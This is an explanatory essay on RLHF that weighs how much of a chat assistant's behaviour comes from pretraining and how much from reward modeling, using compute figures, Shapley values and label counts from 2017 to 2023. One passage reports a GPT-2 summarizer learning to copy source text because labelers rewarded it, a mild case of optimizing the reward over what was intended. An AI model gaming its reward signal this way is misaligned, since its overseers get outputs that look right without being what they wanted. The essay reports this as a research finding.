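# Whether pretraining or reward modeling did most of the work in RLHF

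## How RLHF builds on a pretrained model, and why the credit is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. People pick the best of two or more outputs, and a neural network called the reward model learns from those choices to score any output. A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a second network, by trial and error, to produce outputs that score well. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. It became famous with ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits RLHF with ChatGPT's success.

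The robots and game players of 2017 began as networks with random weights, whereas developers had trained the chatbots to predict text over a very large corpus before anyone compared their answers. Researchers reach opposite conclusions about how much of the finished assistant came from the reward model and how much came from this pretraining.

### One request, five stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in full the RLHF recipe that became standard for language models. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. A request to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old in a few sentences will serve as an example.

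Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most computation. The developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) over a huge body of text, much of it from the web. The result is a base model, here OpenAI's GPT-3. Given the moon request, GPT-3 produced more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a 6-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, attributed this to the training objective. The model was predicting how a random web page containing the request would continue, and such a page may well be a list of similar instructions.

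A base model's continuation can contain the right answer and still be a poor reply. In an example from Lambert, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through further training, including RLHF, gave only Bush's name and his dates in office.

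The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues the training on example answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write the answers they would want a model to give, both to their own prompts and to prompts customers had sent to earlier models. For the moon request, a contractor would write a few plain sentences about astronauts, and the model would train to reproduce them token by token, much as it had trained on web text. According to Lambert, the model learns from many such examples the basic ability to respond reliably in a question-and-answer format. The method is limited because someone must be able to write the answer, and because the training treats that answer as the target without indicating how much worse a different one would be.

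After that, the model generates several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine in OpenAI's case, and a contractor ranks them instead of writing one. For the moon request, the lecture slides *Instruction Finetuning and Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for LLM* include one answer about people who went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth, and another that describes the Moon as a natural satellite, the fifth largest in the Solar System. Both are true, but only the first answers the question. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so a contractor who has already read the prompt can supply many comparisons with little extra work.

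Most choices are less clear-cut. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so each choice is a noisy signal for a network fitted to these choices.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues started with a 6-billion-parameter SFT model and removed its final layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities. They then trained the rest to output a single number for a prompt and an answer.

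The link between that number and a human choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a rule for ranking from paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers. The chance that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference between them:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and the chance climbs toward certainty as A pulls ahead. Elo ratings in chess work in an analogous way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. To fit the scores, developers minimize a loss on each comparison:

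loss = −log P(winner beats loser)

Suppose the reward model currently gives the answer about people 1.2 and the answer about the satellite 0.2. The gap is 1, so the model's estimated probability that a labeler will prefer the answer about people is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. If the labeler does prefer it, the loss is 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and training widens the gap. If the labeler picks the satellite, the loss is 1.31, and training narrows the gap. The push is proportional to the probability the model gave to the outcome that did not happen, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. These pushes cancel when about 73 in every 100 labelers choose the answer about people, so the size at which the gap settles depends on the share of labelers who prefer each answer.

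Only the difference between two scores is meaningful, because adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction and loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores, before going further, so that the contractors' own written answers averaged zero. They also checked how well the scores carried over to other people. Reward models trained on the choices of four groups of labelers predicted a fifth group's choices 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the labelers whose choices they were trained on. Labelers disagreed among themselves often enough that neither figure could have risen much.

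The last stage needs no new human labels. The SFT model becomes the policy, the network that will train against the reward model. The policy writes a complete answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable. Over many rounds, accounts of the landing should become common in reply to the moon request, and satellite facts rare. Developers also subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the model it started from. They can repeat the whole loop by collecting comparisons on the new policy's answers, though in OpenAI's case most of the comparisons came from the SFT models.

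Axios printed InstructGPT's reply to the moon request, a single sentence saying that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them home for everyone to see. The reply is obviously better than GPT-3's, which was a list of further requests. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because GPT-3 had only been pretrained, while InstructGPT had been through both SFT and training with a reward model. A model trained only through SFT might have replied in much the same way.

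Developers have since added a good deal to this recipe. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces it from the single sequence of 2022 to a pattern in which developers train many specialist models and merge them into one. RLHF is now one component of post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, so the reward need not come from human comparisons.

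### The bet of 2017

The idea of a learned reward came out of a different problem, which was how to use reinforcement learning for goals that nobody could write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. A programmer who tries to express either goal as a function of the robot's sensors will often end up with something the robot can maximize without doing what the programmer wanted. An algorithm can instead learn from demonstrations, either by copying a person directly or by inferring a reward from what the person did. But demonstrations don't help where people cannot perform the task themselves, as with controlling a robot that has many joints and a body quite unlike ours.

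RLHF was based on the assumption that people can recognize good behavior even when they cannot demonstrate it. A system could then learn a reward from their comparisons and optimize it. Reinforcement learning systems also needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone could grade, so the reward model graded the behavior that people never saw.

Three processes ran at the same time. The agent acted in its simulator and trained on rewards predicted by a reward network. People watched pairs of one- or two-second clips and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward network was continually refit to the choices so far using the Bradley-Terry rule, with each clip scored as the sum of its steps' scores. To account for human error, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance that the person had responded at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95 percent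 however wide the gap in scores. Among other things, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips this way.

The first clips that people judged came from a policy with random weights. The reward network for the robot tasks had only two layers of 64 units each and also learned the tasks from scratch. The robot acquired all its abilities in the simulator while training on the learned reward, so no earlier training deserves credit for them.

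RLHF began to build on pretrained models when it was applied to language. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) kept the human comparisons and the learned reward but started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model. The policy started as a copy of the pretrained model. So did the reward model, apart from a new final layer, because scoring text requires understanding language. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) added a stage of SFT on existing summaries, then started both the policy and the reward model from the fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues did the same with GPT-3 and a much wider range of requests.

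Language also differs from robotics in that people can demonstrate some of the tasks. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in the body of a hopping robot, but a contractor can write a good explanation of the moon landing, and OpenAI paid contractors to write such demonstrations. The original reason for preferring comparisons to demonstrations applies to only some chatbot requests. The reward model's contribution has to be measured against both pretraining, which supplied the language and the knowledge, and SFT, which had already taught the model to reply.

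### Two answers

On one view, the reward model only selects among things the base model can already do. Labelers rank answers that the model itself generated, and their rankings add no facts or skills. The rankings only change how often the model gives each kind of answer. OpenAI leaned this way when it released InstructGPT. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out by prompting, citing the fact that the procedure used less than 2 percent of the compute and data that went into pretraining. Lambert calls this the elicitation interpretation, in which post-training amplifies valuable behaviors in the base model. A stronger form, the superficial alignment hypothesis, implies that a small set of well-chosen example answers should be enough, with no reward model.

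The opposing view is that selection by a learned reward produced gains that imitation did not. SFT trains the model toward particular answers that people wrote, whereas a comparison applies to a whole response and marks an answer to avoid as well as one to prefer. People can also pick the best of several answers when they could not have written any of them, as the 2017 argument held. Saying that RLHF "only selects" does not settle much, because repeated selection can produce new behavior. The hopping robot's backflip came from many rounds of selection among movements that were random at first, and each round changed what there was to select from. Whether the same thing happens to a language model that the KL penalty holds near its starting point is an empirical question. Lambert accepts the elicitation interpretation but still holds that developers who care about absolute performance cannot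 easily dispense with RLHF. The two positions are compatible, since an ability can come from pretraining and still need a learned reward to bring it out reliably.

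## What "most of the work" can mean

Which stage did most of the work depends on how you measure work. Researchers use at least five measures, which can rank the stages of a single pipeline differently. Some of the dispute over RLHF comes from people using different measures.

### Five measures

The most direct way to measure a stage's contribution is an ablation, in which developers remove that stage, run the others, and see how much worse the result gets. Without pretraining, InstructGPT's contractors would have been comparing strings of random tokens, and the model would have learned nothing about the moon landing from their choices. Without the reward model, OpenAI would still have had the SFT model, which answered requests, although labelers liked its answers less than the final model's. By this measure, pretraining contributed more than reward modeling.

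Removing a stage can make it look more important than it is, because developers might have found a substitute. Suppose OpenAI had spent its comparison budget on more written answers and closed most of the gap that way. Taking the reward model out of the 2022 pipeline would still hurt the results, even though OpenAI would not have needed it. Another measure is therefore how much a developer loses by switching to the best cheaper alternative. Pretraining ranks high on this measure too, since nobody has found another way to build a general chatbot.

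Another measure is the amount of information each stage supplies. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, while GPT-3's pretraining text ran to hundreds of billions of tokens, so pretraining supplies many orders of magnitude more. But the amount of information is a poor guide to its effect, since one bit telling a driver whether to turn left or right at a junction can decide which city she reaches.

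A fourth measure is compute, for which OpenAI published figures. The last is how much a stage changes the model's behavior. Judging by the two replies to the moon request, SFT and RLHF were responsible for nearly everything a user would notice.

A large change in behavior isn't necessarily an improvement, though. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on a family of open Swiss models, gives the average length of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers on three chat benchmarks. Reinforcement learning shortened them from 367 tokens to 253. A later stage of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, lengthened them to 495. We can't tell from the lengths alone which change users would want.

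### What the compute figures show

Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Stage | Petaflop/s-days | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 3,640 | 98.2% |
| SFT | 4.9 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

The figure for reinforcement learning covers a version OpenAI called PPO-ptx, which mixed updates from the reward model with ordinary next-token updates on pretraining text. Some of those 60 petaflop/s-days therefore went to more pretraining. The list doesn't include training the reward model or the contractors' time.

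Pretraining's 98 percent share of the compute in the table doesn't measure how much of the work it did, because the compute a stage uses can change while its effect stays the same. If OpenAI had found a way to train an identical GPT-3 with half the operations, reinforcement learning's share would have nearly doubled, and InstructGPT would have given the same answers. Reinforcement learning also used about 12 times as much compute as SFT, but that doesn't mean it improved the model 12 times as much. The later stages needed little compute largely because they started from a network that could already write.

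Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure that puts an improvement's effect and its cost in the same unit. They start with a model trained with compute C, measure its score after an improvement such as fine-tuning, and estimate the compute C' needed to reach that score by pretraining alone. The ratio C'/C is the compute-equivalent gain. If a fine-tuned model does as well as a model trained with five times the compute and no fine-tuning, the gain is 5.

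Davidson and colleagues put InstructGPT's gain at more than 3,900 on instruction following and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but they found no gain on many benchmarks. They estimated that the fine-tuning used about 0.31 percent of pretraining compute, well below the 1.8 percent implied by OpenAI's own figures, though both are small. They ran no experiments and relied on published results, which often allowed only a lower bound, and they say they do not have high confidence in any single estimate.

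The figure of 3,900 is so large partly because pretraining is a very inefficient way to teach instruction following. A bigger model mainly gets better at continuing web pages, which is what GPT-3 did with the moon request. Any training that teaches the model to answer directly will look very effective compared with more web text. The same model showed no gain on many other benchmarks, as one would expect if the later training mostly taught it to reply and added little knowledge. The estimate also combines the effects of SFT and the reward model, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

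### Why the shares need not add up

When the effect of one training stage depends on the quality of another, each stage's share of the result is ill-defined. A rectangle's area likewise can't be divided into a part due to its width and a part due to its length, and reducing either to zero removes all of it. The effect of reward modeling depends on pretraining because a policy can only learn from good answers if it sometimes produces them, and a better base model produces them more often.

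*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides some evidence of this dependence. It measures models' pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts is correct, before and after reinforcement learning. Models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher one afterwards. This fits the idea that the stages multiply each other, but the same pattern would appear if reinforcement learning added a fixed number of points to every model.

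An example with invented scores makes the problem easier to see. Suppose a test of assistants gives these results:

- with neither stage, 0;
- with reward modeling alone, 0;
- with pretraining alone, 30;
- with both, 70.

Removing pretraining from the full pipeline lowers the score by 70 points, and removing reward modeling lowers it by 40. The two losses sum to 110 points, more than the 70 there were to lose, because the 40 points that require both stages are counted in both losses.

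In 1953, the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide such a total. Each contributor's share is the amount it contributes when it is added to those already present, averaged over every possible order of adding the contributors one at a time.

| Order | Pretraining adds | Reward modeling adds |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining first | 30 | 40 |
| Reward modeling first | 70 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 20 |

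The averages, which economists call Shapley values, sum to 70. Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies a short list of fairness conditions, including equal credit for interchangeable contributors. This is a good reason to use the rule when someone must split a fixed total, such as a bonus between two teams.

This calculation does not settle which stage did most of the work, because half of it rests on an order that no developer would follow. In that order, reward modeling comes first, and the reward model has nothing sensible to score. In the order developers use, pretraining adds 30 and reward modeling adds 40, so reward modeling did most of the work. The same four scores can therefore support either answer, depending on whether the calculation includes the order that no developer would follow.

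The split also depends on what counts as a stage. Suppose we add SFT to the example, that pretraining plus SFT scores 60, that all three stages together score 70, and that nothing works without pretraining. Averaging over the six possible orders now gives 55 to pretraining, 10 to reward modeling and 5 to SFT. The finished assistant still scores 70, but the credit for reward modeling has halved because SFT can do most of what the reward model did.

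Pretraining's share also depends on the units of the score. If the test's designers reported the square of each score, every model would keep its rank, but pretraining's share would drop from 71 percent to 59 percent. Benchmark scores have no natural unit that would rule out squaring them.

Published claims about how much each training stage contributes usually rest on adding the stages in a single order. *Apertus 1.5* reports scores as each stage is added to the previous checkpoint, and concludes that reinforcement learning "does most of the work" on reasoning and instruction following. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, reinforcement learning raised scores by 5.6 and 7.3 points at the two model sizes. It came after SFT and before DPO, and if DPO had come earlier, it might have produced some of that gain. The preference stage was also separate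 from the reinforcement learning stage, so the result is weak evidence about reward models trained on human choices.

### Credit for capability and credit for conduct

Some of the confusion over which stage did "most of the work" comes from not separating capability from conduct. A model's capability is what it can do under favorable conditions, such as a well-chosen prompt. Its conduct is what it does when someone simply asks, including whether it follows the instruction, is honest about how sure it is, and refuses dangerous requests. A training stage can change one a great deal and the other hardly at all.

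OpenAI published an early comparison of this kind in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, the base model averaged 73.7 percent and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0 percent. OpenAI took this to mean that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining. It did not make the same claim for free-response questions, where the comparison would favor a model that follows instructions.

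Post-training changed GPT-4's conduct much more than its exam scores, which stayed about the same. The RLHF model did far better than the base model on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions, and it had learned to refuse some requests. But its calibration got significantly worse. When the base model gave answers a probability of 80 percent, for example, it was right close to 80 percent of the time. We can learn little from this about the reward model in particular, because OpenAI compared the base model with the product of all the training that followed.

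Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) made a similar comparison on newer models in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested the public base and post-trained versions of six models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. To keep the comparison fair, they first gave both versions the same plain prompt, without chat formatting. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, more than it had for GPT-4. The smaller model gained more than the larger one in all three families, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gained only 1.4 points.

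Calibration got worse in all six. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 13.1 points, and using the chat format added another 2.7. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from the user.

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable result for post-training from a different test. Five pairs of base and post-trained models answered 22,267 factual questions from memory, without options to choose from. Accuracy was 7.6 to 10.7 points lower after post-training. Confident errors, meaning wrong answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95 percent, rose from 38 to 104 per base model to 560 to 2,061 per post-trained model. The post-trained models may have lost some knowledge, or they may only have become worse at producing a bare name in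 the form the grading program expected.

Research on the internals of these models favors the view that the knowledge survives post-training. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for where a model stores facts. They gave it a false statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, and replaced its internal state at one point in the network with the state from a matching true statement. If this pushed the model's verdict from false toward true, that point held some of the relevant knowledge. The maps of these points for Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Internal states from the base model also worked when moved into the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had added something.

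They found a similar contrast between truthfulness and refusal. Researchers can often find a direction in a network's internal state that separates true statements from false ones, and another that separates requests the model refuses from those it accepts. The truth direction was nearly the same before and after post-training, but the refusal direction changed. This suggests that post-training shapes refusal more than it shapes how the model represents truth. The statements were short and simple and most of the models were small, so this does not show that post-training leaves every ability unchanged.

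There is also direct evidence that post-training can alter capability. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and they introduced the PPO-ptx mixture to limit the declines. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, SFT lowered models' scores on six general benchmarks by an average of 4 to 8 points, whereas reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model also raised both pass@1 and pass@32, which means the model solved problems that it had previously failed in 32 attempts. If it had only learned to give its best existing answers more often, pass@1 would have risen much more than pass@32.

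Pretraining also shapes some of a model's conduct. Calibration is a kind of honesty that comes from pretraining, which heavily penalizes a model for putting a high probability on the wrong next token. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that nearly all the base models tested, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, but not when they reasoned at length first. A reward model penalizes confident errors only if its labelers do. Earlier research reviewed by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that reward models often score confident answers higher whether or not they are right.

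Huang and colleagues traced confident errors through successive versions of a Llama model. SFT narrowed the range of answers the model considered, and preference training then widened the lead of the top answer, whether right or wrong. They also tried to separate the effect of the new weights from that of the chat format by giving three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models. They conclude that the weights account for most of the increase in confident errors, but their counts do not support this. Without the chat format, about 51 percent of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34 percent for Qwen3-8B and 15 percent for Llama 3 8B. The format matters only because post-training taught the model to respond to it, so this is another case where two causes multiply and cannot be given separate shares.

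The stages after pretraining also don't always change behavior in the same direction. OpenAI reported a gain in truthfulness for GPT-4, but the open models in *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) became 25 percent less accurate on average on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA after RLHF, and SFT caused most of the drop. InstructGPT produced less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, but much more when the prompt asked for a toxic one. Its training had taught it to do what people asked but had done little to teach it to refuse.

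Refusals are the clearest example of a cheaper stage achieving the effect of a later one. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) follows the open model Olmo 3 7B through its training, testing it on a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0 percent of the time, and SFT lowered that rate to 3.0 percent. DPO then raised it, and reinforcement learning brought it only part of the way back, to 3.9 percent in the version built for ordinary chat. Comparing only the base and final models would credit the whole pipeline with a 35-point drop that SFT had already achieved.

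Under the removal measure, SFT would get nearly all the credit, except that reinforcement learning alone can sometimes produce a low unsafe rate too. Olmo's developers also ran reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without any SFT. The unsafe rate fell to 10.3 percent when the training tasks were about following instructions, but rose to 55.7 percent when the tasks were general.

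## Human label counts, from simulated robots to chat models

In 2017, a simulated robot whose network started from random weights learned to run from 700 human comparisons. In 2020, OpenAI used nearly 65,000 to improve a pretrained model's summaries of Reddit posts. If pretraining contributed more than reward modeling, the pretrained model ought to have needed fewer labels than the robot, but it used far more.

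### Robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task already had a reward function, such as a game's score, which they hid from the agent during training and used afterwards to measure what it had learned. They also removed clues that could have revealed the goal, so that the agent had only people's choices to learn it from. They covered the score in the Atari games with a black background, and they no longer ended an episode when a robot fell over.

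People made 700 comparisons for each robot task. As benchmarks, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents directly on the true reward and others on 350, 700 or 1,400 choices from a simulated labeler, a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, the agents nearly matched those trained on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behavior that usually leads to reward later, which made it easier to learn from.

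Human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the simulated ones, depending on the task. The exception was a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where human labels did better. The instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be a useful hint. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the other results average five, so small differences mean little.

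The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 human comparisons per game. On Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. On Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated labels improved a good deal but never matched the true score. Human labels often did about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated labels. On Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge. On the racing game Enduro, human labels beat the true score. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the score. Labelers rewarded any progress toward passing.

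Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviors that had no reward function, giving the feedback themselves. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. Teaching a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg took 800 comparisons, and teaching an Enduro driver to stay level with other cars instead of passing them took about 1,300.

A comparison typically took three to five seconds, so each experiment with human feedback on the standard tasks took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The Atari agents trained for 50 million timesteps, and the clips in 5,500 comparisons covered 275,000 timesteps, about 0.5% of the total. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and that the computing for one game cost about $25. They concluded that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns.

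A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added demonstrations to the method. The agent first learned to imitate recordings of an expert game tester playing nine Atari games, then trained against a reward model. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons per game, about nine hours of labeling at an assumed 750 labels an hour. Most of these comparisons came from a simulated labeler, though some versions used human contractors.

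Adding about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations was enough to beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and on Pong and Enduro the agents played better than the expert. But comparisons alone produced no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,133 comparisons outscored an agent with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

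Human labels were clearly worse than simulated ones on three games, partly because labelers tried to help. On Montezuma's Revenge they penalized the agent for dying, though the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. On Pong they favored hitting the ball over scoring points.

### Style and summaries with GPT-2

When Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language, they began with a very simple task. The model read 32 to 64 tokens from a novel and wrote the next 24. Labelers chose the most positive and happy of four continuations in one version, and the most vividly descriptive in the other. GPT-2 could already write, so it only had to learn which style people wanted.

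Labelers preferred continuations from the model trained on 5,000 such choices over those from the untuned model 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for descriptiveness. More labels didn't help, and the 5,000-choice model won 48 percent of sentiment comparisons and 47 percent of descriptiveness comparisons against a model trained on 20,000. Sentiment may have needed even fewer labels, since Ziegler and colleagues report good results there with 2,500.

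For the harder task of summarization, Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 four-way choices for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to the untuned model's 96 percent of the time on Reddit and 91 percent on news. They also preferred them to summaries written by people, 96 and 84 percent of the time. But the models had become what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers". They copied 71 percent of the sentences in their Reddit summaries whole from the source, and 98 percent of those in their news summaries. Labelers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary, choosing them 55 percent of the time on Reddit and 60 percent on news.

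The model copied selectively. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28 percent of the time, but only 0.2 percent of the time when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi" or "hello". Copying also kept summaries accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 from the untuned model. They had told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and a labeler can check for copying very quickly. So the 60,000 choices taught the model to do something that people rewarded but that the researchers had not quite wanted.

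It is also unclear how many of the 60,000 choices the model needed. The Reddit model trained on all of them beat a 15,000-choice model 79 percent of the time but a 30,000-choice model only 40 percent of the time. On news, the 60,000-choice model beat the 30,000-choice one and lost narrowly to the 15,000-choice one. Differences between training runs were probably large enough to hide any steady effect of more data.

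### Counting the labels

The later projects count different things, so their totals aren't directly comparable. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, OpenAI gathered 64,832 two-way comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report about 13,000 prompts for SFT, about 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. Each reward-model ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, so the 33,000 rankings amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairwise comparisons.

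*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an Anthropic assistant that learned from conversations in which crowdworkers talked with a model and chose between two possible replies at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful reply, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one. Anthropic mostly let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. It collected more than 160,000 comparisons, some of them on models that it retrained roughly every week. Meta's 2023 report on its chat model Llama 2 gives a much larger total, about 1.4 million comparisons.

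| Project | Task | Human labels | Unit | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Eight robot tasks | 700 per task | Two-way comparison of clips | Random weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Backflip | 900 | Two-way comparison of clips | Random weights |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Two-way comparison of clips | Random weights |
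| Ibarz and colleagues, 2018 | Nine Atari games | Up to 6,800 per game, mostly simulated | Two-way comparison of clips | Imitation of an expert |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Style of text | 5,000 per style | Choice among four | GPT-2 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Summaries | 60,000 per dataset | Choice among four | GPT-2 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020 | Summaries of Reddit posts | 64,832 | Two-way comparison | Pretrained model after SFT |
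| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | General requests (InstructGPT) | About 33,000 prompts | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | GPT-3 after SFT |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Conversation | More than 160,000 | Two-way comparison | Pretrained model, no SFT stage |
| Meta, 2023 | Conversation (Llama 2) | About 1.4 million | Two-way comparison | Llama 2 after SFT |

Many later pipelines use comparisons from AI models as well as from people, so their total label counts no longer measure how much human judgment they used.

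### Why pretraining did not shrink the counts

The growth may be partly due to broader goals. The instructions for one of the 2017 robots give a single goal, moving to the right as fast as possible. The reward functions for all eight robot tasks were also simple, with no term more complicated than the product of two quantities such as position and speed. The 2020 instructions for judging summaries list six qualities, including essence, clarity and style, and state that there are no hard and fast rules for trading one against another.

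Ziegler and colleagues come closest to a controlled test, because they used the same model and labeling company for both tasks. For style, 5,000 human choices worked as well as 20,000. For summaries, the model was still copying from the source text after 60,000 choices, but this is weak evidence that summaries needed more labels, because it was unclear how much more data helped.

Covering more tasks explains less of the growth in label counts after 2020. Only 4.2 percent of the customer prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model dataset asked for a summary. If the prompts that contractors wrote had the same mix, about 1,400 of the 33,000 prompts would be for summaries. Ranking four answers to each would give about 8,000 comparisons on summarization, and ranking nine would give about 50,000, still fewer than OpenAI collected for Reddit posts alone. A reward model for many tasks apparently doesn't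 need a full set of labels for each one.

Label noise is another possible explanation. Contractors in the 2018 Atari experiments mislabeled 5 to 10 percent of clips, but labelers disagreed far more on language tasks. When choosing among four texts, where random choices would agree 25 percent of the time, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. Their hired labelers agreed with one another 38 percent of the time on sentiment and 46 percent on Reddit summaries.

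It is possible to estimate roughly how much this costs. In the 2020 study, labelers agreed with each other on 72 percent of comparisons. Suppose there is a right answer to each comparison and that each labeler independently finds it with probability q. Two labelers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

which equals 0.72 when q is about 0.83. The information in a choice that is right with probability q is

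1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

which comes to about 0.35 bits, against 1 bit for a perfect labeler. So the noise would make each label worth about a third of a perfect one. This is crude, since people disagree mostly on close pairs, where the choice matters least. It also fits reasonably well with the 2017 results, in which human labels were at worst about half as efficient as simulated ones on the robot tasks.

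The difference between 700 labels and 64,832 is a factor of 93, so a factor of three is too small to account for it. Ziegler and colleagues also ran an experiment with no labeling errors. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews to score how positive a text was, and a simulated labeler always chose the continuation with the highest score. A small version of GPT-2 still needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as it did when trained directly on the classifier's score. The simulated robots had needed only about 700 simulated labels for a comparable result. In the tests with people, 5,000 noisy choices sufficed, perhaps because the new model only had to beat the untuned one, which is a lower standard.

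The most useful explanation is that in 2017 the agents learned how to move from abundant experience in the simulator, and the labels only had to indicate which movements were better. In Montezuma's Revenge, that experience wasn't enough. An agent that moved at random almost never reached a reward, so its clips gave labelers nothing useful to choose between, and up to 6,800 comparisons produced no progress. The expert's recordings showed the agent where to go.

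Pretraining gives a language model the basic skill that a simulated robot got from its simulator, so there was no reason for pretraining to reduce the number of labels needed to specify the goal. Comparing the 2017 and 2020 label counts doesn't show how many labels pretraining saved, because the goal changed too. Measuring that would require training a randomly initialized network on the same summaries and comparisons, and that network would have no chance of writing a summary.

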